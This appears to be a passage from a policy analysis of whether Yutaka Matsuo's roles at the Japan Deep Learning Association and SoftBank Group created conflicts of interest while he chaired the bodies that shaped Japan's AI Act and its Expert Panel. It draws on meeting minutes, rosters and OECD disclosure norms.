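JDLA earns money from exams, and the Act's articles on training and public education could increase demand for them. *内閣法制局御説明資料* (November 2024), a Cabinet Office briefing paper on the planned bill for the office that checks government bills, justifies the article on training partly on the grounds that people who develop and use AI need to understand the government's guideline especially well. Binding rules would have given companies even more reason to train their staff, so a stricter law could also have increased demand for the exams. The exams therefore gave Matsuo a reason to favour public spending on AI skills, but not clearly a reason to favour a law without penalties.

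The interest of JDLA's members is clearer, because companies that build deep learning systems save money when their legal duties are light. In 2024, JDLA complained to two ministries about the cost of documentation. A chair who helped introduce expensive duties could expect protests from the members.

This probably counts as an actual conflict of interest under the OECD's definition, because Matsuo advised the government on duties that JDLA's members would have to meet. Such conflicts are common, since every industry representative on an advisory panel has a similar interest. This one is also fairly mild, because a general law gives one association's members little advantage over other companies. It would be more serious if he had advised on a contract or licence that a JDLA member wanted.

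### SoftBank and the start-ups

Matsuo's seat on the board of SoftBank Group is a more conventional private interest, since a director has legal duties to the company. He has been an external director since June 2019 and, according to SoftBank Group's *Biography* (2024), sits on its committee for nominations and pay. The company cites his work on government panels among his qualifications, so his public roles add to his value as a director. SoftBank Group's *Appointment of Board Directors* (2026) lists him as a nominee for another term from June 2026. The company classes him as an independent officer, but that label concerns his relationship with the company and its shareholders and does not make him independent of its interests when he advises the government.

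Two months after the Act passed, Matsuo (2025) called its logic "fundamentally sound" in *Message from External Board Director*, because clear rules on matters such as privacy and accountability let people adopt AI with confidence. In the same message, he defended SoftBank Group's investment in OpenAI to doubtful shareholders and said that SoftBank's challenge to the big American technology companies deserved far more support from across Japan. He was writing as a company director in an investor report, not on behalf of the government or the JDLA.

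SoftBank Group stands to gain if more people in Japan use AI, but its interests in regulation are mixed. Its telecoms company, SoftBank, asked in the consultation for the same regulation at home and abroad. Such rules would also apply to OpenAI, in which the group has invested.

Matsuo chaired the meeting on 4 February 2025 that considered the consultation responses, including SoftBank's. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) minutes, *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), do not record anyone declaring an interest or stepping aside. However, the minutes are only a summary, and Matsuo may have informed officials separately.

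Matsuo may also have had interests beyond his JDLA post. His 2021 slides have a heading for start-ups linked to research. Shares in such companies, or public grants to them or to his laboratory, could matter more than the post. When he presented the draft interim report in December 2024, he called for government, industry and universities to continue strong efforts to develop AI models and secure computing power. It is unclear whether he held any such shares, or whether he or the start-ups stood to receive public money from such efforts.

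### What the chair could do

The minutes of AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 for 26 December 2024 show Matsuo using three ordinary powers of a chair. He asked members to approve the draft for consultation and to leave any small edits to him, and he summarised the draft for the prime minister. Nobody objected. His discretion over edits was probably the least important of these powers, because the members had just discussed the draft and could have noticed a substantive change. The summary mattered more, because through it the prime minister heard about the draft from the experts' own chair.

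That meeting and the one on 4 February each lasted half an hour. Nobody objected to the final text in February, but silence at a short meeting with ministers present is weak evidence that everyone agreed. Members did have other chances to object, because the study group had been discussing the subject since August and had met earlier on 26 December. Some also argued for protection at the formal meetings. In February, one member said the state's duty to protect people's lives, property and rights could outweigh short-term innovation.

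The Expert Panel's rules also let its chair influence what the panel discusses and whom it hears. The chair calls the meetings, tells members the agenda, runs the discussion and decides which outsiders to invite. The meetings are normally closed. The chair prepares a summary, which attendees confirm, and may withhold some or all of it from the public if necessary. Officials support the panel and may do much of this work in practice.

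### Disclosure and stepping aside

The OECD expects officials to disclose private interests that could compromise their work, and to give up or restrict those interests or, where this is not feasible, stay out of the decisions concerned. None of the five articles in the Expert Panel's rules requires members to declare an interest or step aside, though the cabinet order and AI headquarters decision that also govern the panel might. The panel's rules also do not show what requirements applied to the Council and the study group before the Act passed.

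The rosters of the Council, the study group and the Expert Panel describe Matsuo only as a University of Tokyo professor, although officials could have included his posts at JDLA and SoftBank Group. The study group's roster gives two posts for several other members. Koichiro Okamoto, for example, appears as both vice-chair of the software association and president of a software company. A communications ministry council roster from March 2025 also lists two posts for an academic, who is a visiting professor at the University of Tokyo and runs the AI company Arithmer.

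Matsuo was open about his three posts. His slides *生成AIの動向と日本の展望* (2024) list them all on one page, as does his laboratory's profile, the University of Tokyo's *Yutaka Matsuo*. But someone who read only the official roster before commenting on the draft report would not have learned that its chair also led an association of AI companies.

The founding rules of a government working group on AI risks require members to discuss matters from a neutral position. Neutrality is the right aim, but the rule is hard to enforce. Disclosure is more practical because it lets others judge whether a member's interests have affected their advice.

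### The case for keeping him in the chair

Few people understand deep learning well enough to advise a government on it, and many of those who do have ties to companies. A panel without such ties might have fewer conflicts of interest but also less expertise. The OECD warns that overly strict rules can deter people from public office. Matsuo's roles were publicly known, the bodies he chaired could only advise, and their members approved the report without objection.

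These are good reasons to want him on the panel, but they do not show that he had to chair it. A chair has to run the discussion fairly, and a specialist can explain the technology as an ordinary member or a witness. The study group's deputy chair, Akiko Murakami, who heads Japan's AI Safety Institute, could have taken over for items that directly affected JDLA or SoftBank Group.

Nobody appears to have published a criticism of Matsuo for combining these roles, though critical articles may exist that are hard to find. He does not appear to have replied publicly on the subject. Nothing in the minutes or company documents shows that a private interest changed his advice.

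### Who else sat on the panels

Matsuo was not the only member with a link to JDLA.

| Body | Members | Members with a JDLA link | Members from consumer groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Strategy Council | 8 | Matsuo, Arisa Ema | 0 |
| Study group | 14 | Matsuo, Ryutaro Okada, Fumiko Kudo | 1 |
| Expert Panel | 16 | Matsuo, Arisa Ema, Yosuke Okada | 0 |

These links vary in strength. Ryutaro Okada joined the study group as JDLA's executive director. Ema was a JDLA director in 2018 and later chaired one of its study groups, a job that normally goes to a director. JDLA's membership page lists her as an expert member, but it is unclear whether she was still a director while the Council worked on the law. Kudo's link is the weakest. JDLA named her as an expert member in 2018, when she worked for a consulting firm, and she sat on the study group as an Osaka University academic.

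JDLA could not have outvoted the rest of the study group. Besides Matsuo, the members were four other academics, two practising lawyers, the head of the AI Safety Institute, one consumer representative, from the national association of consumer advisers, and five people from companies or industry bodies. Those five included Okada and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's largest business federation, so industry would have been well represented even without JDLA.

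No organisation of rights holders had a seat on the study group, and individuals pointed this out in the consultation. The Council included Yohei Sadoshima, who runs Cork, an agency for authors and manga artists. At the Expert Panel's first meeting, in September 2025, he called for openness about training data and a scheme to pay rights holders, similar to the one for music. He also spoke up for creators who use AI and fear criticism for it. His knowledge of both groups was useful, but he did not answer to members, as a representative of an illustrators' or newspaper association would have.

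In other guidance, the OECD says that managing conflicts of interest helps give everyone fair access to policymakers. Declarations of interest by Matsuo would have helped people judge his advice, but would not have given rights holders a seat.

### Would the law have differed without JDLA?

The evidence of JDLA's influence mostly concerns access. Okada sat on the study group, and Matsuo briefed the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's AI project team in February 2023, before the Council existed. By 30 March, the team had drafted *AIホワイトペーパー* (2023), which called for a new national AI strategy and described large language models as a possible trigger for economic growth.

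The team also adopted the aim of making Japan the world's most AI-friendly country. Masaaki Taira, the digital minister, still held to this aim at the meeting of 4 February 2025, calling it an unshakeable basic stance. If Matsuo helped to persuade the party in 2023, he influenced the law long before he chaired the study group. But the team also heard from other experts, and politicians had their own reasons to want economic growth. Matsuo had also sat on a government council on economic policy since 2021, so his access did not depend on JDLA alone.

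The Cabinet Office's papers are the best evidence against a large role for JDLA. Officials had an outline of the bill in November 2024, at least three weeks before the draft interim report appeared. The outline already had 28 articles in four chapters, like the final Act, with the strategy and the headquarters under the same article numbers. It provided for a guideline, official inquiries, training and public education, but had no chapter on penalties. Officials had modelled its provisions on a 2014 law that promotes health research. In January 2025, before the Council and the study group adopted their report, officials explained the bill article by article in another paper.

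Officials may have largely settled the law's design themselves, with the report giving it expert support. Or they may have been writing down what the study group's members had told them since August, as officials attended the group's meetings. The dates fit both explanations, but they show that officials had drafted a law without a penalties chapter before they asked the public about the report. That may concern people who wrote in to demand penalties more than Matsuo's post at JDLA does.

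Other business groups wanted much the same law. In its January 2025 response, the Japan Association of New Economy opposed penalties and, like JDLA and others a year earlier, warned about foreign competitors that ignore the rules. It also opposed a certification scheme unique to Japan, saying earlier schemes had raised costs and kept start-ups out of the market. At the February meeting, according to the Cabinet Office, a member supported the interim report on behalf of the business community.

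Without JDLA, ministers, officials and other business groups would still have favoured promoting AI, and the Act would probably still have had no penalties. JDLA could more easily have affected details, such as the emphasis on training or the wording of guidelines, where it had won a small change in 2024. Matsuo himself probably had more influence than the association. He might well have chaired the Council without the JDLA post, given his university position and his earlier work for the government.

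### The Expert Panel since the Act

At the Expert Panel's first meeting, on 19 September 2025, the members elected Matsuo as chair. JDLA's name does not appear in the attendance lists, and Ryutaro Okada is not a member. But Yosuke Okada, the JDLA director who runs ABEJA, and Ema are both members. The association of consumer advisers had a seat on the study group but does not have one on the panel.

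The panel's minutes are more informative than the earlier ones because they name the speakers. At the second meeting, in November 2025, Yosuke Okada asked for tax relief for small companies that adopt AI and for public and private support for growing AI companies. The minutes give his position at ABEJA, which could benefit from both.

Members with JDLA links have argued for safety and trustworthiness as well as lighter rules. In September 2025, Ema asked the government to add the word "trustworthy" to its aim of becoming the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. At the fourth meeting, in April 2026, Yosuke Okada said the government should keep open the option of requiring the use of AI, rather than people, to ensure that AI systems are safe. The minutes of meetings under Matsuo's chairmanship also include criticism of the Act. Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University,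 pointed out in April 2026 that officials collect information under Article 16 on a voluntary basis, and said that making their guidance and advice more effective was a challenge.

Matsuo has helped set the panel's direction. In November 2025, he presented the issues for discussion on the first AI Basic Plan and the government's guideline, and proposed six working groups. The members agreed without objection. In April 2026, he said the government should organise its policy tools systematically, including laws, guidelines, qualifications, certification and subsidies.

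Matsuo's mention of qualifications is the point in these minutes closest to JDLA's business. He named no exam, and Miho Naganuma of NEC also raised the subject, asking the state in a written comment to set out a framework for AI qualifications and skills. According to JDLA's *Association activities*, the association defines the knowledge and skills its own exams require. A state framework could adopt JDLA's standards, which would help JDLA sell exams, or set different ones and create competition.

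This is a potential conflict of interest as the OECD defines the term. It would become an actual conflict if the panel began to advise on which qualifications the state should recognise. Matsuo could then declare his JDLA post and let another member chair that discussion, while still answering questions about what the exams test.
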